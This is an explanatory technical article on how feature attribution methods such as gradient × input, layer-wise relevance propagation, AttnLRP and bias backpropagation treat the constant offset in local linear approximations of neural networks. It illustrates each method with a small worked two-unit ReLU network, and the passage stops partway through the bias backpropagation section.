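# The bias term in linear approximations of neural networks and how attribution methods handle it

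## Where the constant in a linear approximation comes from

A feature attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each feature of the input a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. In an image classifier, the features are usually pixels and the output is a score for a class such as "dog"; in a language model, the features are pieces of text. People use attributions to check whether a model relies on the right things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, cite a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

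Because a neural network is too complicated to read directly, many attribution methods replace it near the input with a simpler function that has one weight per feature and a constant. A weight times the value of its feature looks like that feature's contribution. The constant belongs to no feature, and attribution methods differ in how they handle it. Papers mostly call it the bias term, but "offset" is less ambiguous, because neural networks also contain learned constants called biases, which are only one source of the offset.

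### Gradients, ReLU and bias parameters

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a linear model, whose class score is wᵀI + b, where I is the image as a list of pixel values, w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. In this model, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score does not have this form, so the paper takes the score's gradient at a given image. The gradient holds one derivative per pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Close to that image, the network's score is approximately wᵀI + b, with the gradient as w.

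Their saliency map, a picture of which pixels matter, then shows the absolute values of w (for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the channels at each pixel). The map leaves out b. They wanted to rank pixels by how strongly the score responds to them, and that response does not involve b. Leaving out b becomes a problem when someone wants the numbers to account for the score itself.

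A feedforward neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a learned constant called its bias parameter, and applies an activation function to the result. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a ReLU unit, the bias parameter sets a threshold. If the bias parameter is −1, the unit outputs zero until its weighted sum exceeds 1.

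A network small enough to work through by hand has two features and two such units:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2) − 1

Unit A is the one with x₁ + x₂ − 1 inside it, and unit B is the one with x₁ − x₂ + 2. The network's bias parameters are −1 in A, +2 in B and −1 at the output. At the input (2, 1), unit A gives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and unit B gives 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, so the output is 2·2 + 3 − 1 = 6. An attribution method has to determine how much of this 6 comes from x₁ = 2 and how much from x₂ = 1.

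### Regrouping the Taylor expansion

The standard way to get a linear approximation is the first-order Taylor expansion. It picks an input x̃, the reference point, and approximates the function by its value there plus the gradient times the distance moved:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ Jᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + ε

Jᵢ is the derivative with respect to feature i at x̃, and ε is whatever the straight-line approximation misses. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, a paper on attribution for transformers (the architecture behind current language models), multiply out the bracket and collect every term that does not contain xᵢ:

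f(x) = Σ Jᵢxᵢ + b̃, where b̃ = f(x̃) − Σ Jᵢx̃ᵢ + ε

This b̃ is the offset. In *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) use the same regrouping to separate what a self-driving car's camera, radar and laser scanner each contribute to its perception.

The offset b̃ is only partly constant. When x̃ is fixed, f(x̃) and Σ Jᵢx̃ᵢ do not change, but ε varies with x. Park and colleagues describe ε as containing the higher-order interactions between inputs. b̃ therefore holds everything that the expansion cannot attribute to a single feature.

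The offset also depends heavily on the reference point. At x̃ = (0, 0) in the small network, unit A is off, unit B gives 2, the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, −1). For the input (2, 1), the linear approximation predicts 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, but the true output is 6, so ε = 4. The features receive 2 and −1. The offset is 1 + 4 = 5, which is most of the output, and 4 of that is approximation error.

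The error disappears if the reference point is the input itself. With x̃ = x there is no distance to move, ε is zero, and the offset becomes exactly

b̃ = f(x) − ∇f(x)·x

where ∇f(x) is the gradient at x. As Achtibat and colleagues note, the feature terms are then the attribution known as gradient × input, which multiplies each feature by the output's derivative with respect to it. In the small network both units are on at (2, 1), so the gradient is 2·(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (3, 1). Gradient × input gives 3·2 = 6 for x₁ and 1·1 = 1 for x₂. These add up to 7, the output is 6, and the offset is −1.

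*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early source for gradient × input, interprets the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Under this interpretation, the offset is the local linear model's prediction for an all-zero input, 6 − 7 = −1. The network's actual output at (0, 0) is 1, because unit A switches off as the input moves from x to zero. The offset is therefore an extrapolation from the slope at x, not the network's response to an all-zero input.

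### Inside one region of a ReLU network

For most functions, a linear approximation is good only very close to the reference point, but for ReLU networks it is exact over a whole neighbourhood. A ReLU either copies its argument or returns zero, which is the same as multiplying it by 1 or 0. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, write this as a mask, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. A small enough change in the input switches no unit on or off, so the masks stay fixed. The network then consists only of weighted sums and added constants, which combine into a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant).

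The input space thus falls into regions, one for each combination of active and inactive units that occurs. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) states this as a representation theorem, with one weight vector and one constant per region. The exceptions are the boundaries, where the argument of some ReLU is exactly zero. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, proves that they all lie on finitely many hyperplanes, so almost every input has a neighbourhood on which the network is exactly affine. The small network has four regions:

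| Active units | Example input | Gradient | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | −1 |
| A only | (0, 3) | (2, 2) | −3 |
| B only | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | +1 |
| neither | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) | −1 |

The offset is constant within a region, but it can jump and even change sign across a boundary. In the region where neither unit is active, the gradient is zero, so the output equals the offset.

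The offset has a formula in terms of the network's own parameters. Take three layers with weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃, bias parameters b₁, b₂, b₃ and masks M₁, M₂. The first hidden layer computes h₁ = M₁(W₁x + b₁), the next computes h₂ = M₂(W₂h₁ + b₂), and the output is W₃h₂ + b₃. Substituting each line into the next gives

f(x) = W₃M₂W₂M₁W₁·x + (b₃ + W₃M₂b₂ + W₃M₂W₂M₁b₁)

The matrix product in front of x is the gradient, and the bracket is the offset. Each bias parameter is added at its own layer and then, like the rest of the signal, is multiplied by every later weight matrix and passes only through active units. Its contribution is zero if its unit is inactive, and can be many times its own value if the unit is active and the later weights are large. Deeper networks only add terms of the same kind, and Armenta gives the formula for any number of layers.

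There is a shorter way to write this. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that for a ReLU network

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x + Σ (∂f/∂bₖ)·bₖ

where the sum runs over all the bias parameters. Every bias parameter gets its own gradient × input, as if it were one more feature. They prove it by treating each bias parameter as the weight on an additional input that always equals 1; Ruiz and colleagues reach the same equation from the masks.

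In the small network, unit A's bias of −1 is multiplied by an output weight of 2 and contributes −2 to the offset. Unit B's bias of +2 is multiplied by a weight of 1 and contributes +2. These two contributions cancel, so the offset is −1, which is the output's own bias. A small offset is therefore not evidence that the bias parameters had little to do with the output. The cancellation can also end abruptly when a unit switches off. At (0, 3), unit B is off, so the offset is −3.

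The constant can be tracked the same way in a transformer. *TensorLens* (2026) writes a whole transformer as a chain of input-dependent linear maps, in which the bias of each block passes through all the blocks after it. An attention layer uses "query" and "key" values to compute how much each position in the text draws on each other position. *TensorLens* absorbs the bias parameters used to compute those values into the resulting attention matrix, so when that matrix is treated as fixed, they affect the weights and add no separate term to the offset.

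### Constants that no bias parameter supplies

Removing every bias parameter may not remove the offset. Srinivas and Fleuret use "implicit bias" for any constant that neither the gradient nor a bias parameter accounts for. Normalisation layers and curved activation functions both produce implicit biases.

Batch normalisation is a layer that puts each unit's value z on a standard scale. Once training is over, it subtracts a stored mean μ, divides by a stored standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. Leaving aside a small number that guards against division by zero, Park and colleagues split the result like this:

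γ(z − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)·z + (β − γμ/σ)

The second bracket, β − γμ/σ, is a constant. β acts as a bias parameter, but γμ/σ comes largely from the average of the training data and can be large. For example, with μ = 3, σ = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer adds −6 to the unit. Srinivas and Fleuret report that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones in practical networks, and may therefore matter more.

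Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, computes its mean and standard deviation from the current input. Doubling all the values that enter the layer therefore leaves the normalised values unchanged, which implies that gradient × input for this step sums to zero (again apart from the small guard number). The whole output of the step would then count as offset. Park and colleagues avoid this by holding the variance fixed at its value for the current input. The rescaling becomes an ordinary multiplication, and β is the only constant left. The size of the offset therefore depends on both the network and how one linearises it.

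Curved activation functions involve the same choice. Near a value z, Srinivas and Fleuret replace an activation function φ with its tangent, φ(z) = φ′(z)·z + b, where b is again an implicit bias. For ReLU, b is zero because both of its straight pieces lie on lines through the origin. For tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, the implicit bias is negligible close to zero. At z = 0.105, Armenta gives nearly equal values for the ratio φ(z)/z (0.9963) and the slope (0.9891). As the curve flattens, the implicit bias makes up more of the unit's value. At z = 2, tanh is 0.964 and its slope is only 0.071, so the slope term φ′(z)·z contributes 0.141 and the implicit bias contributes the remaining 0.823.

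A piecewise linear function can still have an offset in its linear approximation. Armenta's example is hard-tanh, which equals its input between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. Above 1, its value is 1 and its slope is 0, so the offset accounts for the entire output. Achtibat and colleagues make a related point about softmax, which turns N scores into proportions that add up to one. When all the scores are zero, it still returns 1/N for each, which they liken to a "virtual" bias. They argue that a linearisation of softmax should therefore keep an offset.

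Another option is to replace the tangent with a line from the origin through the point (z, φ(z)). This line has slope φ(z)/z and no constant term. Park and colleagues linearise activation layers this way. Armenta uses the same ratios to build a decomposition and shows that it reproduces the output exactly for any activation function, as long as no unit's argument is exactly zero. However, for a curved activation function, the resulting weights are no longer the gradient. For ReLU, the line and the tangent are the same.

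Some recent interpretability tools add constants of their own. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits, which are paths of influence between learned internal features, in diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. It approximates parts of the network's activity with combinations of those features. Its "effective bias" combines the bias parameters, the shifts from normalisation layers and the reconstruction errors. The method stores these errors and treats them as constants, so the effective bias depends partly on how well the approximation worked.

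### One number too many

Completeness is the natural requirement that scores meant to account for the output add up to it. The scores sum to f(x) in one version and to f(x) − f(x′) in another, where x′ is a baseline, an input that stands for "no information". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of each feature's contribution to the prediction, relative to a baseline.

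Completeness gives the scores the same unit as the output, so a reader can compare a score of 3 with an output of 6. It does not determine the scores because, as Wang and colleagues point out, D features have D unknown scores but only one prediction to match. For the small network, (6, 0), (3, 3) and (−94, 100) are all complete. Attribution methods therefore impose further conditions, and two complete methods can still pick out entirely different features as important.

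Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that pass the output value back through the network one layer at a time, splitting it at each unit. LRP imposes the requirement at every step, so the total must stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. Achtibat and colleagues show that the constant at each unit absorbs a share of the value, which is then not passed further back. In the small network, the output of 6 consists of 4 from unit A, 3 from unit B and −1 from the output's bias parameter, so the hidden units receive 7. Whether this breaks conservation depends partly on whether the bias parameters are counted. In the original LRP paper, Bach and colleagues treat each bias parameter as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1, and with that neuron included the total is still 6. Either way, the scores of the actual features do not add up to the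 output.

Gradient × input is complete exactly when the offset is zero, as it is in a ReLU network without bias parameters. Otherwise, the explanation has no score for the offset. A local linear model with D features has D + 1 numbers (D weights and an offset), but an explanation that scores only the features has D. For the small network, the linear model has the numbers 3, 1 and −1, while the explanation has only two scores.

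Raising the output's bias parameter by 10 changes the output at (2, 1) from 6 to 16, but the gradient is still (3, 1) and gradient × input is still (6, 1), so the attribution doesn't reflect the change. Srinivas and Fleuret make the same observation about gradient-based methods generally, and they prove that no map with one number per feature can always both recover the output and depend only on the local linear model. Their result is stronger because they don't require the scores to sum to the output, only that some function of the scores and the input gives it back. For ReLU networks, one more entry is enough to remove the obstacle. Armenta arranges the local model as a matrix with a row for each class, a column for each feature and a final column for the offset, and every row sums exactly to its class's score.

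Offsets are not negligible in trained networks. In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) trained a network with bias parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and it classified 90.9% of the test images correctly. When they left out the offset and classified the images using only the same network's weights times the features, accuracy fell to 71.5%. Even so, most existing attribution methods ignore the effect of bias terms on the output, according to *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023).

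## Keeping the offset out of the feature scores

The simplest treatment gives none of the offset to the features, and there is a good argument for it. In a linear model wᵀx + b, changing a feature changes only that feature's term. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (2019) describes a feature's contribution to a linear model as its weight times its value, with b as a separate term. The offset cancels when two inputs x and y are compared, because f(x) − f(y) = wᵀ(x − y), so it can't explain why one loan applicant scored higher than another. Nothing in the model ties b to one feature more than to another, so any division of b among the features is arbitrary. An equal split over D features, for example, gives b/D even to a feature with zero weight, which the model ignores.

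In a ReLU network, this argument holds within a single region, where the offset is constant, but it is weaker across regions. In the small network, the output is 3 at (0, 3) and 6 at (2, 1), a rise of 3. The gradient × input scores add up to 6 at the first input and 7 at the second, which accounts for only 1 of the 3. The other 2 comes from the offset, which goes from −3 to −1 because the change in the features switched unit B on. So the case for keeping the offset out of the scores is strong if the scores describe how the network behaves near one input, but less strong if they are meant to explain the difference between two distant inputs.

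### Silent omission and open bookkeeping

An attribution method that keeps the offset out of the feature scores can either drop it or report it separately. Gradient × input drops it. For the small network it returns (6, 1), and a reader who knows that the output is 6 can work out that −1 is missing. But people usually view attributions as heat maps, where this check is impossible. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced LRP, scales some of its heat maps by dividing every score by the largest absolute score in the image. That would turn (6, 1) into (1, 0.17), and the heat map would be the same whatever the offset was.

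Listing the offset separately takes little extra work. The explanation of the small network becomes 6 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −1 for the offset, and these entries sum to the output. The feature scores stay the same, so no feature receives a share of the constant. If the output's bias parameter rises by 10, the offset's entry goes from −1 to 9, so the explanation reflects a change that gradient × input misses.

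Papers on LRP don't always make clear which of the two they are doing. The gait study includes the bias in its formula for a linear model, but in its next formula the LRP scores of the features add up to the whole output, with no term for a bias. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the biases out of its main formulas, but it says so, and it adds that the scores of the input tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads) add up to exactly the model's output only if all its biases are zero. Programmers can therefore test a new LRP implementation by setting every bias to zero and checking that the scores add up to the output.

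### The ε-rule and bias neurons

Papers on LRP use "relevance" for the value that it passes back through the network, starting with the output itself. Suppose unit j has relevance Rⱼ and computed the weighted sum zⱼ = Σ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ. In the basic rule, input i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

so an input that supplied a third of the weighted sum gets a third of the relevance. An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from each.

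The bias parameter is part of zⱼ but is not an input, so the inputs' shares don't add up to Rⱼ. Bach and colleagues show that they add up to Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), and describe the difference as relevance that the bias term has absorbed or injected. The extra neuron with activation 1 is connected to unit j with weight bⱼ, so the same rule gives it (bⱼ/zⱼ) · Rⱼ, and all the shares now add up to Rⱼ. Achtibat and colleagues therefore regard the bias's share as preserved.

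Here is the whole calculation for the small network at (2, 1):

| Unit | Relevance to divide | Shares of its inputs | Share of its bias neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | A: 4, B: 3 | −1 |
| A | 4 | x₁: 4, x₂: 2 | −2 |
| B | 3 | x₁: 2, x₂: −1 | +2 |
| Final scores | 6 | x₁: 6, x₂: 1 | −1 |

Unit A has a relevance of 4 but passes 6 to the features, because its negative bias reduced its value and receives −2. Unit B has a relevance of 3 but passes on only 1, because its bias supplied two thirds of its value. The features receive (6, 1), and the three bias neurons receive −1 in total.

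These scores match gradient × input, as this form of LRP always does in a ReLU network. If we write each unit's relevance as its activation times a factor, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ, with a factor of 1 at the output, the rule becomes cᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ(aⱼ/zⱼ)cⱼ. For an active ReLU unit aⱼ = zⱼ, so the ratio is 1 and the rule reduces to the chain rule for computing a gradient. Each feature therefore gets its value times its gradient. The bias neurons account for the offset, and each gets its bias parameter times its gradient, exactly as in Srinivas and Fleuret's formula.

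LRP and gradient × input give different results for curved activation functions. An activation function has one input and one output, so LRP passes all the relevance through it unchanged. For tanh at z = 2, gradient × input credits only 0.141 of the 0.964 output to z and leaves the rest as an implicit bias, while LRP credits all of it to z and records no offset. Bach and colleagues defend this for tanh and ReLU by arguing that both functions never decrease and return zero at zero, so the terms of the weighted sum are still a sensible measure of each input's contribution. The bias neurons in LRP therefore account for the bias parameters, but not for the implicit biases of these activation functions.

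The ε in the rule's name is a safeguard against division by very small numbers. If a unit's inputs contribute 5 and −4.99, then zⱼ is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 splits into 500 and −499. The ε-rule adds a small constant with the same sign as zⱼ to the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

This keeps the shares bounded, but ε also absorbs some relevance, and unlike the bias, it isn't part of the model. With ε = 1 at every unit, the small network's features receive (3.57, 0.50), its bias neurons receive −0.71, and ε absorbs the remaining 2.64. Bach and colleagues point out that a very large ε absorbs all the relevance. Practitioners usually make ε tiny so that its share is negligible.

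How much relevance the bias neurons receive depends on the rule as well as the network. The original LRP paper has another rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. It divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and β times the relevance among the negative ones, where α + β = 1. The bias is included in the group that matches its sign. With α = 2 and β = −1, the small network's features receive (14.3, −0.6) and its bias neurons receive −7.7. The total is still 6, but the bias neurons' share is almost eight times as large as before. Only the simpler rule, with a negligible ε, makes that share equal to the offset of the local linear model.

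### An offset for softmax

Softmax has no bias parameters for a bias neuron to represent. Attention layers use softmax to turn scores, called logits, into the proportions in which one position in the text draws on the others. Ali and colleagues argued earlier that linearising a nonlinear function should typically produce no offset. Achtibat and colleagues accept this for functions that return zero at zero, but not for softmax, because it returns 1/N for each logit when all N logits are zero.

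Multiplication is one of the functions for which AttnLRP keeps no offset. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, gradient × input gives each factor 6, for a total of 12 and an offset of −6. Since a product of zeros is zero, AttnLRP treats this offset as an artefact of the linearisation and gives each factor half of the product's relevance.

The softmax rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion at the current logits. Output j is sⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / Σ exp(xₖ). Its derivative with respect to logit i is sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) if i = j, and −sⱼsᵢ otherwise. Multiplying the derivative by xᵢ gives logit i's term in the expansion, and multiplying that by Rⱼ/sⱼ converts it into a share of output j's relevance. The sⱼ cancels, which leaves

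- xᵢ(1 − sᵢ)Rᵢ from output i
- −xᵢsᵢRⱼ from every other output j

Adding these up over all the outputs gives logit i's relevance, written R′ᵢ to distinguish it from the relevance of the outputs:

R′ᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σ Rⱼ)

The offset receives whatever part of the attribution the logits do not. Arras and colleagues note that this is the same as applying gradient × input to the softmax layer alone.

Softmax turns the logits (1, 0) into 0.731 and 0.269. To explain the first output, we assign it a relevance of 0.731 and assign zero to the other. The first logit then receives 1 × (0.731 − 0.731 × 0.731) = 0.197, and the second receives nothing because its value is zero. The offset absorbs the remaining 0.534, almost three quarters of the first output.

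Splitting that 0.534 equally between the logits causes a practical problem. The second logit would get 0.267 even though its value is zero, and the next step backwards divides by that value plus ε, which makes the result very large. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on the language model LLaMA 2-7b, with a question about an article on Mount Everest. When they split the offset equally, the scores reached magnitudes of around 10¹⁵ and the heat map looked like random noise. When they let the offset absorb its share, the scores stayed between −4 and 4. This is good evidence against equal splitting, but it doesn't show that softmax needs an offset, because the scores were just as small when they followed Ali and colleagues in treating the attention proportions as fixed numbers, which sends no relevance through softmax.

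The 1/N argument also doesn't settle how big the offset should be. With two logits, 1/N is 0.5, and the offset of 0.534 in the example is close to that. But for the logits (5, 0), the first output is 0.993, and the rule assigns only 0.033 to the first logit and 0.960 to the offset, even though the output at zero is still 0.5. The rule computes the offset by extending the slope at the current logits back to zero. Once softmax has flattened out, that slope is too small to account for the rise from 0.5 to 0.993, so the logit of 5 gets almost no credit for causing it.

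Achtibat and colleagues discuss the extreme case, in which an output is so close to 1 that its slope vanishes and all the relevance goes to the offset. They consider this tolerable inside attention, because the layer multiplies the softmax output by the information it carries from each position, and half the relevance passes back through that information. A softmax at the end of a model has no second route. In their experiments, they remove the final softmax and explain the logits directly. They also suggest raising the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 5, the logits (5, 0) behave like (1, 0), and the first one receives 0.197 again. However, the method then explains an output of 0.731 instead of the model's actual output.

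A more basic problem appears when one adds the same constant to every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so its outputs don't change, but the scores do:

| Logits | First logit's score | Second logit's score | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.197 | 0 | 0.534 |
| (2, 1) | 0.393 | −0.197 | 0.534 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0.197 | 0.534 |

Adding c to every logit changes the score of logit i by c(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σ Rⱼ). These changes sum to zero because the sᵢ add up to 1, so the total and the offset stay the same. But the division of credit between the logits is arbitrary. In the last row, all the credit has moved to the second logit, even though the outputs are the same as in the first row. This happens because the rule weights each logit by its distance from zero, and zero is not special for softmax. Softmax returns 1/N whenever the logits are equal, whether they are all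 0 or all 7. This also weakens the original argument, which relies on zero logits representing the absence of input.

In at least one common case, this arbitrariness doesn't affect the scores of the input tokens. Each attention logit is the dot product of a query and a key. In models that don't rotate keys according to their position, a bias in the key computation adds the same amount to all the logits of one query. When AttnLRP's rules are applied further back (with a negligible ε), the key's bias neuron absorbs the key's part of the resulting change and the query's part cancels across positions, so the tokens get the same scores as they would without the bias. The softmax rule may therefore still give sensible scores for words, even though the intermediate scores of single logits don't mean much.

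### Constants in attribution graphs

In an attribution graph, each node is one of a model's internal features, and each edge measures how much one feature contributed to another. The same question of where to put the offset arises at every node. *DifFRACT*, the circuit-tracing method for image generators, builds such graphs by replacing some of a network's layers with transcoders, which are wide networks trained to reproduce a layer's output using only a few active features at a time. It also freezes the attention proportions and the normalisation layers' denominators at their values for the current prompt. With the set of active features also held fixed, the map from one feature to the next is affine.

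The graph explains a target feature's value before its ReLU, h*. The contribution of an earlier feature is its activation times the derivative of h* with respect to that activation, so this is gradient × input with internal features in place of pixels. The constants go into a single number for each target, the "effective encoder bias", and before any pruning the edges satisfy

h* − b*_eff = Σ (contributions of all sources)

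If unit A of the small network were the target, h* would be 2 and the effective bias would be −1. The contributions would be 2 and 1, which add up to h* minus the effective bias, 2 − (−1) = 3.

In a real network, b*_eff includes bias parameters, the shifts from normalisation layers, the constant part of each attention layer (what the frozen layer would output if its inputs were zero), and small corrections for rounding in the attention layers. The larger errors, where a transcoder fails to reproduce the layer it replaces, get their own nodes in the graph. *DifFRACT* could have included the transcoders' bias parameters in those error nodes without changing the mathematics, but it keeps them separate so that an error node measures only what the transcoder failed to capture.

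Recording the constant also helps measure the effect of pruning, which the method needs because the full graphs are too large to read. The contributions should add up to h* − b*_eff, so any shortfall after pruning measures how much influence the pruning removed. By default, pruning raises the average relative error by about 4 percentage points. Without the recorded constants, there would be no way to tell whether a shortfall came from missing edges or missing biases.

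The effective bias is not a node, however, so a reader who looks only at the graph can wrongly conclude that the inputs activated a unit. Suppose unit A is the target and the input is (0.3, 0.4). Both contributions are positive and add up to 0.7, but the bias of −1 brings h* down to −0.3, so the unit is off.

The effective bias b*_eff also generally changes with the prompt, because the constant part of an attention layer is weighted by attention proportions taken from the current prompt. It is therefore not constant in the sense that the argument from linear models requires. *DifFRACT* calls the components of b*_eff input-independent, but this is true only in the frozen model.

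## Dividing the offset among the input features

The argument for dividing the offset among the features is that they help produce it. A unit that computes ReLU(wx + b) passes on both wx and b if their sum is positive and neither if it isn't, so the features help determine whether b reaches the output. Wang and colleagues describe this connection in their survey of gradient-based methods and call for research on how to divide the contribution of bias terms among the input features. In the small network, unit A's bias adds −2 to the output at (2, 1) and nothing at (0, 0), and only the features differ. If x₁ and x₂ switched unit A on, it seems fair to attribute the −2 to them.

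Dividing the offset also makes the scores add up to the output. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes an LRP score as the share of the prediction that a feature contributed, apart from what the biases and the stabilising term absorb. If the biases' share were divided among the features, this description would be exact, provided the stabilising term is negligible. Dividing the offset matters most when it is large. The survey notes that few ReLUs are active in the deep layers of a trained network, which shrinks the gradient and leaves more of the output to the bias terms. Gradient × input then distributes little of the output among the features.

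However, the argument doesn't cover the whole offset. The output bias of −1 is present for every input, and unit B's bias of +2 turns it on even at (0, 0). Only unit A's −2 clearly depends on the feature values. The rules below still divide the whole offset among the features.

### Equal and proportional shares

The simplest rules modify LRP. Equal sharing treats each of a unit's N inputs as if it had supplied 1/N of the bias:

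Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ/N) / zⱼ · Rⱼ

The numerators now add up to zⱼ, so the inputs receive all of Rⱼ. The reasoning for sharing the bias equally is that nothing links it to one input more than to another. Achtibat and colleagues describe equal sharing as common practice and give the formula for any linearised function, with the linearisation's offset in place of bⱼ.

Proportional sharing gives more of the bias to inputs that contributed more. An input that supplied two thirds of the weighted sum, before the unit added its bias, also gets two thirds of the bias. Its contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ grows by the factor zⱼ / Σ xₖwₖⱼ, the zⱼ cancels, and what remains is

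Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σ xₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

This is the basic LRP rule with the bias deleted from the denominator, which spreads the bias over the inputs. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023), for example, leaves the bias parameters out of its backward passes so that the relevance of all the points in a brain scan sums to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) keeps the bias in the denominator, as the basic rule does. Both papers call their method LRP, so a reader can't tell from the name alone whether the offset was spread over the inputs.

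Here are both rules for the small network at (2, 1):

| Step | Equal shares | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| Output passes 6 to A and B | 3.50 and 2.50 | 3.43 and 2.57 |
| A passes its part to x₁ and x₂ | 2.63 and 0.88 | 2.29 and 1.14 |
| B passes its part to x₁ and x₂ | 2.50 and 0 | 5.14 and −2.57 |
| Final scores | 5.13 and 0.88 | 7.43 and −1.43 |

Both pairs of scores sum to 6 (apart from rounding), but x₂'s score is positive in one pair and negative in the other. The difference comes from unit B, which has contributions of 2 and −1 and a bias of +2. Equal sharing adds 1 to each contribution, which cancels the −1 from x₂. Proportional sharing gives x₁ +4 of the bias and x₂ −2, because their contributions are 200% and −100% of the weighted sum of 1.

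Proportional shares become unstable when contributions nearly cancel, because their sum is in the denominator. At (2, 1.9), unit B's contributions are 2 and −1.9, so its relevance is multiplied by 20 for x₁ and by −19 for x₂. The final scores are 39.3 and −32.4, for an output of 6.9. At (2, 2.1), they are −30.7 and 37.8, for an output of 7.1. Both units are on at both inputs, with the same gradient (3, 1) and offset −1, so the network's local behaviour is identical and only the proportional shares have changed. At (2, 2), the rule divides by zero. The basic LRP rule avoids this problem here because it divides by unit B's full value, which is about 2.

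The ε-rule adds a stabilising term to the denominator, which limits how large the scores get when the denominator is small but absorbs some of the relevance. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) also uses this term. At (2, 1.9), a stabilising term of 0.1 would double unit B's denominator and lose half of the unit's relevance. The scores would then no longer sum to the output, although the bias was divided among the inputs to make them do so.

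Achtibat and colleagues warn that leaving out the bias can also reverse signs. At (1, 2.9), unit B's contributions are 1 and −2.9. They sum to −1.9, and the bias of +2 brings the unit to 0.1. Dividing by −1.9 gives x₁ a negative share of unit B's relevance, even though its contribution is positive.

Equal sharing avoids this problem but causes another at the same input. Unit B contributes only 0.1 to the output there, and its half of the output's bias lowers its relevance to −0.4. The next step divides by the unit's value of 0.1, so unit B passes −8 to x₁ and +7.6 to x₂, and the final scores are −7.1 and 12.0 for an output of 4.9. The same failure produced noise in LLaMA 2-7b when Achtibat and colleagues split the offset of softmax equally. In the same test, an "identity rule" that assigns each softmax output's relevance to the matching logit made the scores explode in the same way.

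### Bias backpropagation

In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang and colleagues avoid these divisions. They leave the gradient part of the local linear model unchanged and divide only the offset, using an algorithm called bias backpropagation (BBp). Adding a feature's share of the offset to its gradient × input score then gives a complete attribution.

BBp works backwards from the output, and every unit holds an amount β of the offset. The output unit starts with its own bias parameter. Each unit j then divides its βⱼ among its inputs, and αᵢ←ⱼ is the fraction that goes to input i. If input i is itself a unit, it adds the contribution of its own bias parameter to what it receives:

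βᵢ = (∂f/∂bᵢ)·bᵢ + Σ αᵢ←ⱼβⱼ

The sum runs over all units j that input i feeds. The algorithm repeats this step until it reaches the features, which have no bias parameters and just add up what they receive.

The features' shares sum to the offset as long as each unit's fractions sum to 1. In that case, the sum of β over a layer equals the sum over the next layer plus the contributions of the layer's own bias parameters. It is therefore the total contribution of all the bias parameters from that layer through the output layer. At the features, the sum includes every bias parameter exactly once and equals Σ (∂f/∂bₖ)·bₖ, which is the offset.

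The proof works for any fractions that sum to 1, so it says nothing about which fractions to use. Wang and colleagues propose three options. Option 1 treats the bias as compensation for the contributions. If a unit has a negative bias, they reason, its positive contributions were larger than desirable and the bias had to pull the sum down, so the largest positive contributions should get most of the bias. If the bias is positive, the negative contributions were too strong, and the most negative ones should get most of it. The fractions come from a softmax:

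αᵢ←ⱼ = exp(sᵢ←ⱼ/T) / Σ exp(sₖ←ⱼ/T), where sᵢ←ⱼ = −sign(bⱼ)·xᵢwᵢⱼ

T is a temperature, which they set to 1, and inputs with a contribution of exactly zero are left out and get nothing.

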